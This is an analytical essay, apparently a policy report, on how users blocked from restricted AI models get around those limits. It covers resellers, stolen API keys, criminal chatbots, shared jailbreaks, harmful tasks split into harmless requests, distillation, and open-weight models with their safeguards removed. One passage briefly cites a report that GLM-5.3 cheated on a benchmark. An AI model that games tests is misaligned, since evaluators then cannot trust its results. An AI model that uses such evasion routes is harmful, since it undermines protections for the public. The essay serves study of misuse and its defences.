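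Some companies can buy access through foreign subsidiaries instead of a reseller. A Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), cites the Financial Times' finding that OpenAI and Google sell AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. This is lawful because the US export rules apply to mainland China, not Singapore, although a few of the most advanced models are off limits. Anthropic closed this route to its own models in September 2025 by refusing any company more than half owned by firms from an unsupported country.

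### What the provider can see

According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), such a service picks an account from a pool, attaches that account's credentials to the customer's request and forwards the text. The reseller can read the whole conversation and knows which customer sent it, while the provider sees only the conversation and the pool account. A customer's requests may be spread over many accounts, each of which may also carry other customers' requests.

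Anthropic traced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, to an account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Those customers had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, and the classifiers let it through because the work focused on weakening the virus. A Chinese studio behind more than 20 fake dating apps also reached Claude through resellers. In two weeks, the studio used over 4,700 invented personas to talk to at least 25,000 people.

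The blocked chikungunya application led Anthropic to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists, in countries where Claude is unavailable. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator was back within days. The platform's developer then set it to use other companies' more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse.

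That last step matters more than the quick return. The effort of moving elsewhere often keeps crime from being displaced, but these researchers could keep typing into the same window while the platform chose a model that would answer. When an intermediary does the switching, it removes most of the effort that might have made a blocked user give up.

Content filters worked better than the regional ban in the case of one researcher, who used Claude from an unsupported region to work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher spent several weeks using Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judges that these models provided mostly clerical help.

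Since April 2026 Anthropic has also asked some users for photo ID and a live selfie, and signs of resale can trigger the check. Qian expects resellers to get past it by paying other people to verify, as buyers did with the identity scheme Worldcoin, where scans of strangers' irises sold for under $30. A student might balk at paying that for one account, but a reseller can spread the cost over many customers. People who sell images of their faces risk having them reused to open bank accounts in their names.

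### Stolen keys and Storm-2139

Someone who buys a stolen API key pays the thief, while the provider bills the key's owner for the usage. The provider sees an established customer whose usage has changed. Either the provider or the owner can cancel the key in minutes, but only after one of them notices the misuse. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks and broke into a French retail chain during that time.

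The best-documented case is Storm-2139, Microsoft's name for a network that sold access to the company's Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft noticed the abuse in late July 2024 and found that the thieves had collected customers' keys from public websites. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), "creators" built the tools, "providers" adapted and sold them, often at several price levels, and users made illicit images, including sexual images of celebrities. The sender of an email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one of the services had more than 3,500 users, but the sender may have been a rival with a grudge.

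Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court on 19 December 2024, and the judge authorised it to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in several countries. Microsoft reported no arrests, damages or final judgment in its announcement. The four named defendants are all abroad, so a Virginia court may struggle to enforce a judgment against them.

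Microsoft credits the seizure with disrupting the group and deterring its members. The evidence is mostly that members afterwards speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, blamed one another and emailed Microsoft's lawyers to inform on each other. They were clearly alarmed, but their alarm doesn't show how many customers stopped making the images and how many found another seller.

In an earlier case from December 2023, Microsoft seized the websites of Storm-1152, a group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Microsoft says sign-up traffic immediately fell by about 60%, roughly the share of sign-ups it had considered abusive. These were ordinary Microsoft accounts rather than AI access, and the immediate drop doesn't show whether abusive sign-ups stayed low in the following months. Still, an intermediary that serves thousands of people is worth suing because so much of the supply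 runs through it. Police could not cut off as many underage smokers in a day by going after the friends who supply them.

### Criminal chatbots

Criminals also sell chatbots built for fraud and hacking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* lists these chatbots, jailbreak prompts and stolen keys among the things hackers buy from one another. Rather than train a model, the seller can give a mainstream one a new name and a set of instructions and run it with stolen keys, much as Storm-2139's providers sold altered access to Microsoft's service. Anthropic mentions a Telegram bot from 2025 that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers.

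The customers pay to avoid opening accounts and finding jailbreaks themselves. If the chatbot runs on a hosted model, the provider sees many conversations built on the same instructions, which should make them easier to link than the mixed traffic of a general reseller. The provider can then cut off every customer at once by banning the accounts.

A provider has no such power over a chatbot that runs on an open-weight model. Roye Bass of the security firm Halcyon told Axios that attackers can now build their own tools by downloading GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. This removes the seller, who would otherwise be a target for enforcement. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that much AI-written malware still isn't very good, and that few criminals have the skill to use AI at scale. Sellers who make AI easy to use will therefore probably keep finding customers.

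### Why people share jailbreaks

A jailbreak takes effort to find but almost none to copy. A narrow one helps other people only if they want the same thing done, whereas a universal one helps anyone with a task in the class it unlocks. Fable 5's testers found no universal jailbreak before its launch. Buyers who split the expense can beat a safeguard that would be too expensive for any one of them to beat. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 2,000 hours to find at $100 an hour, or $200,000. Few fraudsters would spend that alone, but 1,000 buyers could cover it for $200 each.

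Sharing a jailbreak also makes the provider more likely to discover it. Suppose each user has a 0.1% chance per day of exposing it, either by triggering the provider's monitoring or by posting it publicly. The jailbreak would last about 100 days with ten users and about ten days with 100 users, so either group would get about 1,000 days of use in total before the provider noticed. If the repair then took two weeks, the group of ten would get another 140 days of use and the group of 100 another 1,400. These numbers are invented, but they show why fast repairs matter most against jailbreaks that spread widely. A small group that keeps quiet may be able to use a jailbreak for months before the provider notices.

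There is little evidence on how long jailbreaks last in practice. All 30 public techniques failed in the single-message test of Fable 5, so publishing a jailbreak seems to shorten its useful life, at least against the best-defended models. Anthropic took less than three weeks to develop a fix for the bypass Amazon reported, but it was working under a government order with the model switched off. A jailbreak that criminals share privately could last much longer.

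One AI lab trying to copy Claude sent it over 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to make it reveal its private reasoning. Most failed, and the lab used the ones that worked in a much larger campaign. DeepSeek and Moonshot both used another method for the same purpose, but Anthropic doesn't say whether one learned it from the other.

When a provider fixes a hosted model, every user gets the fix at once. Hackers on Russian-language forums are already discussing how to jailbreak GLM-5.2, but because it is an open-weight model, its developer cannot update the copies they have downloaded.

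### Harmful tasks split into harmless requests

A harmful task can be split into requests that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) measures how well software can detect this. It uses a score called AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

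| What the detector checks | Detector | Ordinary jailbreaks | Split tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One request at a time | Small model, as published | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| One request at a time | Small model, trained on examples of the attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| A user's most suspicious requests together | The same trained small model | – | 0.79 |
| A user's most suspicious requests together | Larger model | – | 0.86 |

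The larger model scored only 0.71 on split tasks when given one request at a time, so looking across requests improved its detection a great deal. But when misusers are rare, even a detector with an AUC of 0.86 can wrongly flag many more people than it catches. Among 100,000 users, of whom 100 are misusers, such a detector set to flag 1% of the harmless users would catch about 21 misusers and wrongly flag 999 other people. This assumes that suspicion scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width. That might be good enough to choose accounts for a human to review, but not to ban anyone automatically.

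Detection got worse when harmful requests were a small share of everything a user sent, because false alarms rose sharply. Current detectors are probably better than these, which relied on Llama models from 2024. The method also assumes that the provider can link all of a person's requests, which resellers prevent. A provider that finds a reseller's pool may therefore have to treat the whole pool as a single suspicious user, including customers who only want help with their code.

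### Copying a model through its answers

An ordinary reseller has to forward every question to the provider's model, so its customers lose access when the provider bans its accounts. Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, avoids this dependence. A lab that has collected enough answers can train a model that it controls and keep using it after a ban.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had traced further campaigns to seven Chinese labs. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Better detection may account for some of the increase.

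The labs buy much of this access from resellers that also serve ordinary customers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, parts of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Qian objects that American officials treat the resellers as a tool the labs designed for copying, when the resellers mainly serve a much larger public. Both views can be true, since ordinary customers' traffic helps to hide the labs' traffic.

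Copying a model is easier to spot than most misuse because it takes so many requests. One request for careful data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts suggest copying. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against all the accounts together.

Stronger safeguards have pushed at least one lab to other models. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wanted to give its GLM models Fable 5's hacking skills, but gave up on Fable because its safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The restriction protected Fable and delayed Zhipu somewhat, but it didn't stop the project.

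The US government advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) is less reassuring about Fable. It says Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. It also calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, but infers this largely from the scale of the campaigns. The advisory is careless in places. For example, it says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, before either model was released.

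The agencies advise companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly change the answers they give suspected copyists so that the answers are less useful for training. An honest customer mistaken for a copyist would then get worse answers without knowing it. Users objected to the same thing when Anthropic put hidden limits on Fable.

How much danger copying passes on is disputed. According to Lawfare, Anthropic warned US lawmakers in a letter that Alibaba's campaign would help Chinese companies reach the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview sooner. Anthropic also says that its own experiments produced copies with improved biology or hacking skills even when the collected answers barely touched on those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over. It gives no figures for those experiments, and it has reasons to stress the danger because it competes with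 these labs and campaigns for export controls against China. Still, Moonshot and Zhipu publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone blocked from Claude can download a model that learned partly from its answers.

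## Open-weight models as a substitute for restricted ones

Someone who reaches Claude through a reseller still depends on Anthropic, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model and has the right hardware can run it without an account, a seller or an internet connection.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can share copies with any number of people, and the developer can't see what they do with it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, points out that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't withdraw them afterwards.

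These properties affect both substitution (*s*) and the harm of each substituted use (*h_s*) in the harm formula. Once someone has downloaded a model, substitution can continue indefinitely, and each use may do more harm because nobody is monitoring it. The user has to find a supplier again only when they want a better model, whereas underage drinkers need a new supply each time they drink.

### Removing the safeguards

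Stripping the safeguards from a downloaded model has become much easier. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that this used to require a senior data scientist. Free software now does it, sometimes within minutes, on a laptop that costs about $400. Most people don't even need to do that, because they can download a model someone else has already altered.

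In May 2026 the hosting site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by the most popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, reported more than 5,000 in September and none in 2023. It also said the number was rising steadily, so its lower figure probably reflects a different way of counting. Neither figure measures how much the models are used. Many may be versions of the same few models, and some users want them for good reasons, such as security research.

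There is a little direct evidence of people switching from trying to bypass a restricted model's safeguards to using an open model instead. On one cybercrime forum, a user asked how to get around an AI model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended a tool that strips the safeguards from open models. Nobody knows how common such advice is or how many people follow it.

### How far open models trail in hacking

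How much a blocked user loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far its capabilities lag behind those of the restricted model. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated this lag for hacking in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Each was a candidate for the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released.

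AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, and on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish by itself. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight usually require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The range AISI describes in detail, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model attempted it ten times.

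| Test | Open model | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None: it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Over 7 months |

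AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones falls outside the newer range of four to seven months. The model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best model at hacking even in its own time. The range therefore describes the best open model, and a user who chose V4-Pro for a long attack would be further behind. The gap has probably narrowed, but it is hard to say by how much, because the old and new ranges overlap and the new one is based on two models. AISI may also have slightly underrated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

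### How to read a lag

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving an open model a test, finding the earliest leading closed model that did about as well, and counting the months between the two releases. This method works only for abilities that open models already have.

Suppose the best closed model scores 40 in January, 50 in March and 80 in April, and an open model released in June scores 50. The lag is only three months, but the open model is 30 points behind the best closed one, and an open model that scores 80 could be two months or two years away.

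AISI says that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched only the models from February. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the April jumps.

The lag also varies by task. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched a month after GLM-5.2, shows how uneven progress can be. In joint tests by AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models (CAISI, 2026). K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs.

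K3 did much worse at writing exploits for 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. The most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker take over the target. The best American models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average, and K3 for none. A single number for "the cyber lag" would hide this difference.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weak at exploits. That would make sense, because a lab that trains on a closed model's answers learns little about requests the closed model refuses. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) gave up on copying Fable 5's hacking skills for much the same reason. If distillation is the cause, safeguards on closed models also limit the open substitutes, at least until someone copies a less guarded model. But there may be other causes, such as how Moonshot chose to train K3.

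### What makes switching difficult

The best open models are too big for ordinary computers. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. The $400 laptop can only run, and remove the safeguards from, a much smaller model. So the thousands of altered models are mostly not the ones that trail restricted models by only a few months. A person working alone at home usually can't get close to the best open performance while keeping their use private.

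Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that free programs now run compressed models on consumer hardware, and that capable small models keep appearing. This will gradually weaken the hardware barrier, but small models won't necessarily catch up with large ones, because the large ones are improving too.

Users who can't run a large model themselves can pay a company that hosts it. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open-weight models' lower prices therefore encourage substitution, whereas teenagers who turn to illegal sellers have to find them first.

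A provider that hosts an open model can restrict what users do with it, but may choose not to. When AISI and CAISI tested K3, before Moonshot had published the weights, the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. V4-Pro occasionally refused, and AISI simply asked again. Moonshot's licence requires some businesses that host K3 to sign a separate agreement, which Moonshot could use to demand filters, but a criminal with a private copy would ignore the licence.

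Running an open model on rented machines leaves some oversight in place, since the cloud company knows who pays the bill even though it may not see the conversations. Criminals can also use other people's hardware. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens, Reuters, January 2026) reported that hackers could easily take over computers running open models. Researchers had found thousands of servers running such models outside the big platforms' controls, and hundreds of the models on them had no guardrails.

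All this takes skill, so Tse and colleagues think the largest open models mainly help well-resourced attackers for now. But those attackers are the most likely to do serious damage. If a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, others can use it without repeating the work, though they still have to pay for hardware.

The weaker performance of open models is also an obstacle. In tests on The Last Ones, the two best American models finished the attack in six and seven out of ten runs, while K3 finished it in one. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If K3's true success rate is 10% and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt with one of the best American models. Failed attempts would be riskier on a real network, where someone might notice them, than in The Last Ones, which has no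 defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The institutes also tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, but a blocked user gets the guarded version. For that user, the relevant comparison is between an open-weight model that is mediocre at hacking but will help and an American model that is excellent at it but refuses most requests for advanced attacks.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

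OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) examined how much harm someone could do with the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss. OpenAI used "malicious fine-tuning", which meant training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It gave the model web browsing and tasks related to creating biological threats for the biology training, and practice challenges of the kind that security students solve for the hacking training.

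The altered gpt-oss still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which it considers a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss added at most a little to what people could do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The method is good because it measures what an attacker could turn the model into, rather than how often the released version refuses. But the reassuring result depended on a comparison with the closed models of 2025. By mid-2026 the best open models could match Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at many hacking tasks, and criminals were already doing damage with Opus and weaker Claude models. A developer who repeated OpenAI's exercise today could no longer assume that the worst-case version would be less capable than the models hosted providers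 worry about.

Comparing each new model with those already available can also let the total risk grow a great deal over time, because each release passes if it adds only a little to what people can already download.

### Would a ban drive users out of sight?

In July 2026 Lawfare described reports that the Trump administration was considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Beijing was apparently also weighing limits on exports of Chinese AI, including open weights, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the Chinese government hasn't decided how to balance openness against control. If it chose control, the coverage of restrictions could rise sharply, because the strongest open models are Chinese. Users would still have the weights already released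 and any new open models from other countries, such as Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta plans to publish.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative would make matters worse. Most countries can't train a leading model, so open weights are their main way to get AI without depending on a foreign provider. If governments cut off that supply, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels, foreign clouds and suppliers beyond the reach of Western rules. Activity would then move from places where someone can partly audit it to places where almost nobody can.

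The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but not what share of the blocked use continued. The cigarette surveys that left out everyone who had quit have the same gap. Most of those employees were presumably trying to get their work done, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what misusers would do.

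The argument that a ban would drive use out of sight works better for customers of American hosts and clouds, who could move offshore, than for people who run models on private machines. People in the second group are already unsupervised, so a ban can't make them any harder to see.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) defends a ban on models that fail a safety assessment. MacCarthy argues that users have to download weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from a company like Amazon, and that American law can reach both. Copies would survive, but he expects ordinary users to find them as unattractive as stolen credit cards on the dark web. He compares the objection that criminals would ignore a ban to the same objection against gun control. He concedes that offshore hosts and users are a problem, and looks to cooperation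 with China to solve it.

MacCarthy is probably right that most users would stop using a banned model, but most users aren't misusing it, and a fraud gang has less reason to obey than a law-abiding company. The ban would work best against casual misusers and people who need a large model, because they depend on a host or a cloud provider. It would do little about small models that run on a laptop. It also wouldn't remove models that people have already saved, though anyone who wanted a newer one would have to find another copy.

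A policy that stopped people from substituting open-weight models for restricted ones would harm some users with strong claims to an exception. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that commercial AI services often refuse authorised security tests, and that running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do this work. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, argues that activists need open models to fight authoritarian governments.

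Gomes proposes building the controls into chips instead. New chips would keep a tamper-proof record of large training runs, restrict the most powerful models to approved machines, and lose some of their abilities if they didn't check in with an authority. This could help a regulator track large models, but it is poorly suited to the problem of stripped safeguards. As Gomes himself stresses, removing safeguards takes a negligible amount of computing, so a log of large training runs would miss it. Displaced users would go to older chips, which will be around for years.

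### Anthropic's proposals and their critics

In late July Anthropic denied ever wanting to ban open models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a rule would push honest companies towards American suppliers without changing which models misusers use.

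Amodei proposed that governments take three other measures: keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, crack down on large-scale distillation, and require safety tests of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release.

The measures on chips and distillation would mainly delay the release of better open models, though how long is uncertain. In the meantime, people who want to misuse AI would keep using the open models they already have. DeepSeek built its R1 model under export restrictions, which Gomes takes as proof that chip controls aren't enough, though the restrictions may still have slowed the company down. Labs that lose one source of answers for distillation can turn to another, as Zhipu did.

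If only the United States required testing, a developer elsewhere could publish an untested model, and anyone in the world could download it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too.

Critics doubted Anthropic's motives. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has called its strategy "regulatory capture", accusing it of frightening the government into strict rules that would crush smaller competitors (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that both companies stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open models. Nvidia organised an industry letter warning that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas" (quoted in ComplexDiscovery). EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*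 (2026) reports that over 270 organisations had signed it by early August. OpenAI and Google signed late, but Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) points out that Anthropic didn't sign and has never released an open-weight model.

Anthropic and Nvidia both have an obvious interest in this debate, Nvidia because people who run their own models need chips. Amodei answers the charge of regulatory capture by proposing to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure, as long as AI companies don't set the capability threshold alone.

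The firm's stronger objection is that keeping weights closed hinders only the lower tiers of attacker, since a state can train its own model or steal one, and closed weights would only delay it. This may be true of states, but the lower tiers include most of the people who would commit fraud or extortion, and stopping or delaying them would still have some value.

### Releasing models in stages

Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model step by step as evidence of its safety accumulates, rather than choose between fully open and fully closed. Tse and colleagues similarly sort models into three zones. Developers publish models in the green zone and hold back those in the red zone. For models in the yellow zone, they might offer access through an API first, or only to vetted researchers. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in this way.

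The framework also says an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer gives up control of it. This standard is sensible, though demanding for companies that compete by giving away strong models.

A user turned away during the API stage can wait, use the company's previous open model, or go to a rival. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. One careful developer therefore achieves little if an equally capable model is available elsewhere. Restricting downloads to approved users also stops working once a single copy leaks.

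### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also remove hazardous material, such as texts on making biological weapons, from the data before they train a model, which leaves less for an attacker to unlock. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences. In the studies they cite, models trained on filtered data resisted later harmful training far better than models given safeguards only after training, and did just as well on unrelated tasks. Attempts to erase knowledge from a finished model have been less successful because they tend to hide it rather than remove it.

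Filtering training data has limits. A user can give the model the missing documents or connect it to a search engine, and it may reason well about what it reads. Researchers also don't know exactly which texts produce which abilities. Hacking ability is likely to be especially hard to filter out, since much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

Someone who wanted knowledge that a developer had filtered out of a model could find the right documents, which takes some expertise, or download an older, unfiltered model. An old model slowly becomes less useful for hacking as companies fix the flaws it can exploit and defenders get better tools. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen doesn't go out of date in the same way, so filtering in biology would help most if developers adopted it before anyone published a model capable of serious harm.

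## The delay between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete hacking attacks. Less than five months later, a Chinese company published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could do much the same. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on AI access restrictions, because defenders had the capability for a known length of time before anyone could download it.

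An attacker needs a software flaw and an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Claude Mythos Preview worried Anthropic because it could also turn flaws into partial exploits and combine these into a whole attack, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measured exploit-building, and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

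Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it commercially (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). About 40 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software, which included up to $100 million of free use.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, while letting selected security partners use it. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*. By then, defenders had had Mythos Preview for 143 days, or about 20 weeks, the last two of which were due to Z.ai's own delay.

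### How close GLM-5.3 came

Several organisations used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome. Anthropic counted only complete exploits, while others gave partial credit for each of 16 steps towards one, so their percentages are much higher than Anthropic's.

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | Anthropic | 50 | Mythos Preview 56 |
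| Taking control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview 6%, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 0% |
| ExploitBench, partial credit | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5 78.0% |
| ExploitBench, partial credit | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 52.1% | Claude Opus 4.8 32.6%, GLM-5.2 21.0% |
| Multistage attacks, 13 scenarios | Irregular | 3 completed at least once | – |

Anthropic's figures come from *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). The gap between 50 and 56 could easily be chance. Anthropic takes the second result to mean that GLM-5.3 crossed a threshold that earlier models had not, but 4% is a small number to base that on. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous.

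GLM-5.3 was further behind the newer restricted models. In Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, it was well below Mythos 5 at building exploits but slightly ahead at finding flaws, with 84.5% against 83.8% on a test called CyberGym. That lead means little, because Epoch AI considers the best models to be already near the highest achievable score on CyberGym.

Z.ai has a commercial reason to say its model matches Anthropic's. KrASIA reports that Z.ai's shares rose over 2,000% between their January listing and late June. But Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, got nearly the same result on ExploitBench. The American testing centre CAISI, in an assessment published on 17 September, judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. CAISI's ExploitBench score for the model was equivalent to about 61%, which was higher partly because CAISI counted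 the best of three attempts. Like the Japanese institute, CAISI doesn't sell models, but it belongs to a government that treats Chinese AI as a rival.

日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 at first scored under 4% in the Japanese institute's test, worse than its predecessor. In 32 of the 41 tasks, the model had never submitted its work to the grading tool. The institute changed how its software passed information to the model, and the score rose to 52.1%. A tester who stopped after the first run would have thought the restriction was still delaying the spread of the capability. The institute didn't retest Opus 4.8 with the new settings, so that model's score may be too low.

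ExploitBench runs V8 without the other protections in a real browser, and a model may have seen solutions to known flaws during training. Anthropic also ran a test closer to a real attack, in which a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

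GLM-5.3 did less well at attacking whole networks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but closed models had begun to show similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its individual runs on the same benchmark. GLM-5.3's three of 13 is 23%, but that counts a scenario as completed if any attempt succeeded, so GLM-5.3 is further behind than the two percentages suggest. Irregular's benchmark appears in the safety reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers, so the firm has a commercial interest in demand for such tests.

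In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 performs about as well across many hacking tests as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. That would be around February, before Mythos Preview existed. So 143 days is a fair estimate of the delay for building browser exploits, but the delay for hacking in general was longer and may not have ended with GLM-5.3.

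### GLM-5.3's safeguards

Z.ai's two weeks of hardening had little effect on what GLM-5.3 would refuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but Irregular got a similar result with GLM-5.3, which refused none of its tasks.

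Cornelißen puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 privately at 217 GB, far beyond an ordinary laptop. Hosted access is cheap by comparison. The Japanese institute estimated that its 41 tasks cost about $679 in total at the going rate, or less than $17 each.

### What defenders did with the time

Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing's defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but they don't say how many were patched. That is a serious omission, because finding a flaw doesn't protect anybody until someone writes a fix, the software company ships it, and users install it. If a defender found a flaw in May and the company still hadn't fixed it by 28 August, it was still open to an attacker with GLM-5.3.

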